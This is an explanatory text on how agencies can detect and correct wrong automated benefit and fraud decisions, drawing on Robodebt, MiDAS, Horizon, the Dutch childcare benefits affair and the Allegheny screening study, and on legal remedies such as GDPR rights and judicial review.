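The agency's software makes 800 wrong decisions a month. If 10% of the people affected object and 70% of them win, the agency corrects 800 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 56 errors and leaves 744. Even that is optimistic, because 300 of the 800 received money they had no right to and are unlikely to complain. Among the 500 people whom the software wrongly refused, the same percentages give 35 corrections:

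| Share of the 500 who object | Corrected if 70% of them win | Corrected if all of them win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 50 |
| 20% | 70 | 100 |
| 50% | 175 | 250 |

Doubling the number of people who object helps more than making the reviewers perfect. If its reviewers are already reasonably good, an agency with a little money to spend should therefore probably spend it on the letter and the form first.

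A 10% objection rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants responded, although the court could enter a judgment against those who didn't. The audit by Worledge and colleagues found defects that a debtor could have raised by responding, so the low response rate doesn't show that the claims were sound. Benefit claimants may object more often than debtors because they have recently been in contact with the agency and want something from it, but they may also fear annoying the people who decide their next claim.

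If Huq is right that people with money and education object more readily, an objection procedure can widen the gap between groups. For example, if 20% of wrongly refused native-born claimants object and 5% of immigrants do, and reviewers treat both groups equally, native-born claimants will get four times as many corrections for the same number of errors.

The agency can't use the success rate of objections to estimate how many refusals were wrong. Suppose 100 people object, 50 of whom have a good claim. Reviewers correctly reverse 35 refusals and mistakenly reverse 5, so 40% of objections succeed. Applied to all 2,000 refusals, that rate would suggest that 800 were wrong, when only 500 were. A low success rate could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers reject good objections. To find out how many claimants who didn't object were wrongly refused, the agency has to check a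 random sample of their cases.

The agency can also rely less on each claimant to object. An advice centre or trade union could object for a whole group, much as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for Uber's French drivers. The agency could phone people whose declared income conflicts with the payroll record, instead of waiting for them to write. When a reviewer learns from the warehouse worker that her employer reported back pay as ordinary wages, the agency can look for her colleagues in the same payroll file, including those who threw the letter away.

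## Correcting decisions based on wrong or biased data

Correcting one payroll figure and rerunning the software may be enough to get the warehouse worker her benefit. Other kinds of wrong or biased data need a different remedy, and some cannot be detected from the file of the person they harm.

| Fault | Can a reviewer of one file notice it? | Where to look | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false entry about one person | Often | Payslips, contracts, the person herself | Correct the entry and decide again |
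| A record matched to the wrong person | Often, if the reviewer asks | Address, identity number, the person herself | Break the link and decide again |
| Data obtained unlawfully | Rarely, because the data may be true | A note of where the item came from and which law allowed it | Stop using the item and decide again on other evidence |
| Training data shaped by past discrimination | Almost never | Results compared across groups, and the history of the data | Decide this case without the score, and retrain or withdraw the model |

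Records can be matched to the wrong person more often than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 people in a country share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. They form 499,500 pairs, so about 23 pairs will also share a birth date. Software that matches records by name and birth date could therefore credit the warehouse worker with a stranger's wages. The reviewer would see an ordinary second job and might conclude that the worker had hidden it. The stranger's wages are accurate, so the agency has to break the link rather than correct the wages, and mark the link as broken so that the next data import doesn't restore it.

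Unlawfully obtained data may also be accurate. Suppose an investigator got the worker's bank data from a department that had no legal power to share them. A reviewer can discover this only if the file records the source of each item and the legal basis for holding it. Once the reviewer discovers it, the agency should set aside the bank data and whatever it derived from them, including the score and any note that she "appears to conceal income". It can still refuse the claim if lawful evidence supports a refusal.

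Biased training data can greatly distort scores. Suppose two districts each have 5,000 claims, of which 4% are fraudulent. In the immigrant district, which investigators check most, they have checked 2,000 random claims and found 80 frauds. In the other, they have checked 200 random claims and found 8. If engineers treat every unchecked claim as honest, the model learns a fraud rate of 1.6% for the immigrant district and 0.16% for the other. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how many claims the investigators checked in each district. Training the model only on checked claims would give 4% for both, but only because the investigators chose claims at random. If they had chosen on suspicion, a gap might remain. A reviewer with one claimant's file can ignore the score, but can't tell from the file that the training data distorted it.

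### Why rereading the same record confirms the error

A reviewer who sees only the data the software used can check little more than whether the software read it correctly. In the worker's case it did. The payroll record shows €4,200, and the score follows from that. The only conflicting figure on the screen is the €1,500 she declared, and most reviewers will believe an employer over a claimant who wants money. The file will then seem to contain two findings against her, although both rest on the same figure. Automation bias makes this mistake more likely, but an alert and sceptical reviewer could easily make it too.

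More documents help only if they would look different when the record is wrong. Last month's bank statement adds almost nothing, because it shows the same single €4,200 transfer as the payroll record. Statements from the months before would show that her wages were missing. A payslip that lists €2,700 as back pay would also settle the matter, even though it comes from the same employer. Before asking for a document, the reviewer should consider what it would show if the claimant were right.

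### The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when a score is wrong but they have other information. Workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the placement score is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

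For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to December 2017. They studied 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

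The workers investigated 66% of all the calls that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked only because of a wrong score. So they noticed some difference, but still followed the wrong marks more often than not. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since a call that just misses the threshold can still be worrying.

The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have carried the mandatory mark whatever score was displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The workers were probably right to worry, since more than half of the investigated families in the 11 to 15 band whose scores were too low went on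 to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Scores that were too high had a less clear effect. When a score exaggerated the risk, workers were noticeably less likely to investigate only if the score was in the highest band. This matters for the housing agency because an exaggerated score costs the warehouse worker her rent money. The study is better evidence that reviewers can spot a danger the software missed than that they can clear someone it wrongly suspects.

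The workers had heard the call and could open the county's administrative data, where a family's history was still correct even if the score had left it out. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this probably helped, and ask whether staff hired after the software arrived would do as well.

The software displayed no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have decided they didn't need to open the original records. As it was, they seem to have compensated for the fault case by case without realising it existed.

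However, the error was in calculating the score, and the underlying records were mostly sound. If the county's database had attached another family's history to a child, the call would have been the workers' only evidence against it. The study also measures mistakes against the correctly calculated score, which could itself be unfair. That score draws on welfare, behavioural health and criminal justice records, so the county may have more data on families who have asked for public help. The researchers found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the score, but their method can't show whether workers corrected any bias in the model.

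### Horizon

British courts had far less evidence to check a faulty record against. The Post Office's faulty accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls that subpostmasters, who run local branches, couldn't explain. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025)).

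In the Allegheny study, a worker who doubted the score could open the records behind it, whereas a subpostmaster who doubted a shortfall could see the branch's figures but not the system's error logs or code. Accused subpostmasters could say that the money had never gone missing, but the court had to weigh that against a printed account from a large public institution. English law made the imbalance worse because it presumes that computers work correctly.

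Until 2000, the law started from the opposite position. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

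The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted on changing this in 1995. The Post Office, which prosecuted its own subpostmasters, was among the organisations that responded (Computer Weekly), and the Law Gazette writes that it "got its way". In 1997 the Commission recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, a rule that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up as "the computer is always right".

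The presumption is fairly weak on paper. A defendant only has to show that the software may have failed, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But even that requires some evidence about the software, which the prosecutor or its supplier usually holds. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

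The government has argued that the wrongful convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a new rule could not stop a party from misleading a court (DIGIT). This argument has some merit. Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either, because the Post Office could have called a witness to say that Horizon was working. But a prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable must at least answer questions about its faults, whereas under the presumption the prosecutor can say nothing until the defendant finds a fault.

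### The state of reform

The presumption still appears to be in force in December 2026. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) describes proposals for reform that lawyers and computer scientists sent to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020. The ministry asked the public for evidence between January and April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

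The ministry wanted any change to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, because computer evidence appears in so many prosecutions that a strict rule could slow the courts down. But this boundary is awkward because a breathalyser also uses software to turn a measurement into a number, and a driver cannot inspect it, just as a subpostmaster could not inspect Horizon.

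In February 2026, the House of Lords considered an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament). A milder version in March would have abolished the presumption that computers work correctly and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have avoided pointless arguments over undisputed records, which were a weakness of section 69. But a judge might decide that a defendant who had never seen the error logs had no reasonable challenge, which would in effect restore the presumption.

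Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He also cited a letter in which she wrote that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that the criminal courts in those countries have continued to function (Parallel Parliament).

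The bill became law on 29 April without the amendment (Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026)). The next set of rule changes, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October. They don't cover computer evidence, though later rules may. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has campaigned for reform for years, wants a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts regularly update (Computer Weekly). Such a code could help clarify what a prosecutor must disclose, which a short statutory test would leave open.

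Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the court service's own IT that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

The ministry's review concerns criminal trials, so it would not directly help someone in a dispute over housing benefit. But an agency can choose not to presume that its own records are right. If a claimant gives a plausible reason to doubt an entry, the agency can accept the burden of proving the entry correct, much as the French law of 1978 required in most disputes over personal data. This takes little effort when the agency can phone the employer and the claimant cannot make the employer answer.

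### From a wrong entry to a new decision

When the warehouse worker disputes the €4,200, the agency should check the figure against an independent source, correct the record, decide again without the wrong figure, tell everyone who received it, and look for other decisions that used it. The GDPR gives her rights that help with most of these steps, but it leaves gaps.

While the agency checks the figure, she can ask it to restrict its use of the figure under Article 18. The agency may then store the figure, but may use it only with her consent or for a few purposes such as legal claims and important public interests. An agency that has received such a request should be very cautious about sending another refusal based on the same figure.

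Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so €4,200 is wrong as a measure of her usual monthly income, even though the employer did pay her that amount last month. She can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The simplest correction is to keep the total and label €2,700 of it as back pay. Both the employer and the agency need to do this, because if the agency corrects only its own copy, the employer's next file may overwrite it.

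The right to correct the record does not include a right to a new decision. The agency could change €4,200 to €1,500, tell her in writing and leave the refusal in place. She may also have to use the objection procedure, unless the law requires the agency to reopen the case, as Germany's tax code does for wrong data from employers. It is safer to ask for the correction and a new decision in one letter. The person who makes the new decision should not see the old score or any notes based on it. The agency should backdate any payment to her original claim, because the delay was not her fault.

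If the agency also sent her income to the city office that sets childcare fees, Article 19 requires it to tell that office about the correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell her who the recipients are if she asks. She should ask, because the city office must still recalculate her fees, and she may have to request that separately. The GDPR doesn't count public authorities as recipients when they receive data for a particular inquiry under the law. If a fraud investigator obtained the payroll record that way, Article 19 might not require the employer to report the correction to the investigator, but the agency should report it anyway.

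The same duty applies if the agency erases unlawfully obtained data. But the worker may need those data to prove what happened, so she may want to ask the agency to restrict them under Article 18 instead, which preserves the evidence but stops most uses of it. These rights help her much less when the model was trained on biased data. She can correct her own address or income, but that will not change what the model learned from other people's data.

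### Finding the other decisions

The agency should next search for everyone else affected by the same payroll file. Suppose the employer paid back wages to 60 people that month, 12 of them had applied for housing benefit, and the agency refused 9 of those 12. A reviewer can reopen all nine cases in just over two hours at 14 minutes each. The agency can find these cases only if it has recorded which data each decision used. If it deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, it may be unable to trace a mistake discovered a year later.

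The agency could search for refusals with a score of 74, for refusals of people who work for the same company, or for any decision that treated back pay as ordinary income. The last search takes the most work, but it would also find people with other employers and people whose benefit the agency had reduced but not refused. If a rule always counts a month's total pay as normal income, the agency would need to correct the system as well as these files.

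The Post Office cases show that a correction limited to one faulty program can leave out similar cases involving another. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which ran on floppy disks and also had faults. When the campaigner Lord Beamish first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about it. He told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases and that the government had agreed to pay compensation, but that the Post Office was opposing the first case to reach the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament). In one case, the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was still waiting. In June, an influential group told the Post Office that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026)).

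Other organisations had also prosecuted subpostmasters. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, brought about 100 cases over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, more than two years after Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions, critics were still accusing the department of being slow to review its own cases (Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026)).

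## Correcting a faulty design in all the cases it affected

If the housing agency's software always counts a month's total pay as normal income, correcting the warehouse worker's record will help only her. Suppose this rule causes 60 of the agency's 500 wrong refusals each month. If 10% of those people object, each of the four officials will see one or two of the six objections, and each objection will look to them like a dispute about one person's wages. Over a year, the officials could grant all 72 objections and still leave 648 people wrongly refused, and the software would keep applying the rule.

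The first reviewers see more cases, but each file looks plausible, and even careful reviewers who have learned to apply the rule will reach the same wrong answer as the software. *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) argues that correcting an error in one case does not fix a systemic problem. It calls for a body with access to the system's full documentation to judge whether the system is fair and lawful, because the reasons for a single decision reveal too little.

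Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each kept a faulty design for years while people were reviewing individual cases.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It went back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

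Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office has the correct total of A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that averages A$1,000, so he seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, he appears to owe A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525. He owes nothing, but an official who checked the tax figure and the arithmetic would find both correct.

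People could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could consider new evidence and make a fresh decision. The Canberra Times reports that Terry Carney, who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, first ruled against a Robodebt in March 2017. He found that averaging was not strong enough evidence of a debt, and that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid one. He could see the fault in the method, but each ruling decided only the case before him.

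Carney told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unlawful. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would have become public. By accepting each ruling, the department gave up only the debt in question and kept using the same method. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

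Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a major 2017 ruling against the debts (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). The department also had no system for studying tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The Ombudsman also quotes a Federal Court judgment that the government should have followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed them so that a court could settle the question.

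In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

An internal reviewer with the student's payslips could have cancelled his debt. A reviewer who read Carney's reasons could also have refused to confirm any debt based only on an average, which would have helped people who no longer had their payslips. But only senior officials could stop the software from producing more debts, so a reviewer could best help everyone else by making sure those officials knew about the rulings.

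The Royal Commission had criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to hinder the scheme. In 2024, the Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that none had published an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate debts affected by a different way of assigning income to fortnights. It would follow its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on that interpretation. The department may have had a good legal argument, but people with these debts now faced two conflicting official views of what they owed.

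### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS in October 2013. The software sent claimants questionnaires when their records differed from employers' wage reports. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they didn't, a fixed sequence of rules called a "logic tree" led to a finding that they had knowingly deceived the agency. The software had no way to assess intent, and some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant said that any mistake was unintentional.

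The agency also spread wages evenly over time. Khadija Cole's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 a week for 13 weeks. That could have been a salary or the result of dividing a total by 13, and a call to her employer might have shown which. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

Staff sometimes made the decision, but they applied the same logic trees. It could also be hard to tell whether staff had been involved. The agency's witness said that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case. But the decisive steps appeared in the log as "batch", the label for automatic processing, and took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

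The error rates of 93% and 85% that people quote for MiDAS come from different stages of the agency's review. The first stage covered 22,427 cases, and the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017)). The full results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

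| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

These figures cover only people who had not appealed. They also measure false findings of fraud, not false findings of overpayment. The agency said that most people whose cases it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. Someone who had received $1,000 too much by mistake owed $1,000, but the penalty for fraud could raise that to $5,000.

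The agency had plenty of warning from appeals. The state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings had been upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). Many other people missed the 30-day deadline to appeal because they did not know they had been accused. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency had not notified people properly.

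Objecting on time did not necessarily protect people either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he objected within the deadline. It still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and declared its findings void, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

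In a 2021 ruling in the Cahoo case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described who inside the agency had known about the problems. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection. When people phoned her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

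The director switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff told her that the software was finding fraud too often. The shutdown did not immediately help people whom the system had already accused. Hyon Pak said he first learned of his 2014 fraud finding when the agency took his federal tax refund in 2016. The agency later reversed that finding too.

An examiner allowed to depart from the logic tree could have phoned people who hadn't answered, asked employers for weekly wages and refused to infer intent from silence. The 44% reversal rate suggests that adding an investigator without changing the rule is not enough.

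### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part. Parents there can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, describes what went wrong. According to a summary of the findings by NL Times (2020), from 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the cost. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

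A risk model helped determine which parents a civil servant would check. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The tax authority also admitted that it had singled out about 11,000 families because they had dual nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

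A civil servant who checked these files could easily have missed the bias. Suppose there are 10,000 parents of Dutch descent and 10,000 of foreign descent, and 20% of each group have made a small mistake. The authority checks 500 parents of Dutch descent and finds 100 mistakes, then checks 1,000 of foreign descent and finds 200. The civil servants see the same rate of mistakes in both groups, so they can't tell from their files that the selection is unfair. To find the bias, someone has to compare the people selected with everyone who applied.

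The repayment rule would then make the unequal selection cause unequal hardship. If each of the 300 parents underpaid by €100 but has to return a benefit of €8,000, they repay €2.4 million in total, two-thirds of it from parents of foreign descent. Checking 750 parents from each group would divide the repayments equally between the groups but leave the total at €2.4 million. Reclaiming only the missing €100 from each parent would reduce the total to €30,000, but parents of foreign descent would still repay two-thirds of it. (The figures are invented.) The authority therefore had to correct both the selection and the rule.

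A second parliamentary inquiry examined how the affair could have happened. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concludes that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law underlay much of the misery. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the report also found that the cabinet and parliament had failed, that agencies including the tax authority had acted unlawfully, and that judges had offered no protection. Parents who went to court therefore often faced a judge who applied the same harsh approach.

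A civil servant could have asked for a missing receipt, explained the decision and distinguished a mistake on a form from fraud. But if the rules required full repayment, even a sympathetic civil servant would have had to demand it or break the rules.

### What the software, the rules and the officials contributed

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether clerks following the same rules by hand would have done the same harm.

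| | Software | Rules and policy | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Applied averaging to very large numbers of people | Treated a yearly average as proof of fortnightly income | Kept the method after tribunals rejected it |
| MiDAS | Made findings overnight and started collection automatically | Treated silence as fraud and imposed penalties of up to four times the overpayment | Did not act on a lawyer's warnings |
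| Dutch childcare benefits | Helped select parents for checks, unequally | Allowed or required large repayments for small mistakes | Used nationality unlawfully and treated mistakes as fraud |

Clerks averaging income by hand would have produced the same kind of unlawful debts, but probably far fewer, so the software in Robodebt mainly increased the scale of the error. Self-Employed Australia quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and better software would not have prevented this misconduct.

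In Michigan, the agency wrote the logic trees and its contractor coded them, so a false finding of fraud usually came from the agency's rule and not from a programming mistake. Some hardship came from the law itself. The state had restricted eligibility for unemployment benefits two years before MiDAS started, and Bridge Michigan reports that the qualifying share of jobless residents later fell from 40% to 27%. Even a perfectly accurate system would have refused anyone the new law excluded. A reviewer can't change the law, but can report how it affects people so that legislators know.

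### From one error to every affected case

To find a faulty rule, an agency first has to record why its reviewers override the software. Suppose the housing agency's four reviewers fully check all 2,000 refusals and override 400, of which 48 concern back pay. Each reviewer sees only about 12 of these cases among 500 files and may not notice a pattern, but together the 48 cases make up 12% of all overrides. Reviewers should choose the cause of each override from a short list and add a sentence of explanation, because free text alone is hard to count.

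Michigan's agency did this kind of count when it reopened its cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals involved wages it had averaged over a quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). If it had counted the reasons for successful appeals in 2014, it might have found the problem years earlier.

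Overrides reveal only the mistakes reviewers notice, so the agency should add objections, court rulings and the results of random checks to the same list. The Australian Ombudsman recommends reporting reversals, settlements and withdrawals to senior executives every quarter. Settlements are easy to overlook, and an agency that settles every difficult case before a ruling can keep a bad rule for a long time.

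Once a cluster appears, a lawyer should compare the rule with the statute, and engineers should run test cases through the software. For the back-pay rule, they could enter two fictional claimants who earned the same amount over six months, one paid monthly and the other in a single sum. If the statute bases eligibility on usual income and the software refuses only the second claimant, the rule is wrong. This test takes minutes. The agency should also check whether the reviewers are wrong, since four people with the same training can share a misunderstanding.

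The agency should then suspend the rule while it works on a permanent correction. If the rule affects 100 refusals a month, 60 of them wrong, reviewers can decide all 100 by hand in about 23 hours. The agency should also pause any debt collection that depends on the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. If a fault affects a whole group, the pause should also cover people who have not complained.

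Someone needs clear authority to order the correction in every affected case. The housing agency could require its head to act within ten working days of any ruling that a rule is unlawful, either by accepting the ruling and suspending the rule, or by appealing and pausing collection until the appeal is over. The agency could then no longer quietly comply in one case while continuing to apply the rule in all the others.

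Next, the agency has to reopen past decisions without waiting for complaints. If the rule has been in use for 18 months, there are 36,000 refusals, and checking them all at 14 minutes each would take 8,400 hours. A search for claimants whose pay suddenly rose in the month of the decision might find 1,500. Checking these would take 350 hours, or about three months for one reviewer. The agency should also check a random sample of the other 34,500, in case the search was too narrow.

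Michigan agreed in a court settlement to suspend collection and to review the fraud findings made when decisions were automatic, including those that nobody had appealed. This review led to most of the 44,000 reversals. Government Technology reports that some of the cases went back to 2007 and that the original documents were often no longer available. If a finding was based on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. This is a good default for old cases, because claimants should not lose when the agency can no longer prove its accusation.

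Finally, the agency should repay people and compensate them for the consequences. A refund of the benefit does not cover late fees, interest on a loan or the cost of an eviction. Michigan said it was refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. A separate lawsuit over the seizures was settled for $20 million in 2022, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. But a time limit excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan (2022)). Many of those people could hardly have known in time that a faulty system had harmed them. An agency that compensates people on its own initiative can include those whom a time limit would exclude from a lawsuit.

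The Australian government agreed in 2020 to settle with Robodebt's victims for A$1.2 billion. The Royal Commission later judged a further compensation scheme too complex and proposed raising benefit rates instead, according to SBS. Higher rates would help people who need support now, but not victims who have since found work.

Some losses can't be refunded. Dutch courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the benefits scandal, although this count may include removals that the scandal did not cause. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help, and in 23 cases the children were back home (DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024)).

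## Taking an automated decision to court

If the housing agency keeps applying its back-pay rule after the warehouse worker objects, she can ask a judge to stop it. The judge has no career at the agency to protect, can make it hand over documents that its own reviewers have never seen, and can give orders that it must obey. But orders don't always work quickly. The credit agency in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* lost in court in 2019 and still gave the woman it had assessed no more information. The Australian government accepted each tribunal ruling against Robodebt's method but kept using the method.

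### An appeal or judicial review

If the worker lives in England, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which decides the case afresh. It can read her payslips, listen to her and award the benefit itself. If that tribunal gets the law wrong, she can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the legal error and normally accepts the first tribunal's findings of fact.

Judicial review takes place in the Administrative Court. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that the court asks whether an authority followed a fair procedure, stayed within its powers and reached a decision within the range of reasonable ones. It doesn't usually ask whether the decision was right. The three types of case therefore reach different faults:

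| Fault | Appeal that decides afresh | Appeal on law | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false payroll entry | Can correct the result using new evidence | Only if the first tribunal made a legal error, such as ignoring the payslips | Sometimes, if the mistake is beyond dispute or the agency failed to make an obvious inquiry |
| Training data shaped by past discrimination | Can decide without the score, but the model stays in use | Only if the first tribunal relied on the score unlawfully | Can rule that the agency should have checked for discrimination |
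| A rule that contradicts the statute | Can refuse to apply it in this case | Can correct the interpretation for later cases | Can declare the rule unlawful |
| Usual result of winning | The benefit | A new decision by either tribunal | The agency must decide again |

A fresh appeal is usually the worker's best option. It costs nothing to bring, and she won't normally have to pay the agency's lawyers if she loses. English courts also tend to refuse judicial review to people who had a suitable appeal. Judicial review is more useful for challenging the rule or the software itself, and a charity or campaign group can often bring the claim.

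### Showing that software was used

If the refusal letter doesn't mention software, the worker can ask for her data and an explanation under the GDPR. But in England she must apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. The agency can sometimes lawfully take three months to answer a data request, so even if she asks on the day she is refused, the answer could arrive just as her time to go to court runs out.

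She should therefore write to the agency at once to say that she is considering a claim, and ask whether software scored her case, whether anyone read the file and what that person could change. Public authorities in judicial review have a "duty of candour", which requires them to explain the relevant facts even when these harm their case. Lawyers disagree about when the duty begins. In disputes about automated systems, Lord Sales would apply it before the claim starts, because the claimant has to persuade a judge that she has an arguable case before the claim can proceed. He also thinks courts should be more willing to extend the three-month time limit.

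Agencies' records can include information that their letters leave out. The Michigan log, for example, labelled fraud decisions "batch". A claimant could ask to see the same kind of entry for her own case.

### Obtaining the logic: the BOSCO case

A claimant can know that software was involved without knowing what it did. English judicial review relies mostly on written statements, and courts rarely order an authority to disclose documents or hear witnesses in person. Lord Sales expects this to change in cases about software, where courts may have to admit more expert evidence, let each side question the other's experts, and restrict commercially sensitive code to a small group who promise to keep it confidential. He also expects claimants to rely more on design documents and training manuals. That seems sensible, because a manual's instructions for entering back pay may expose a bad rule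 faster than thousands of lines of code.

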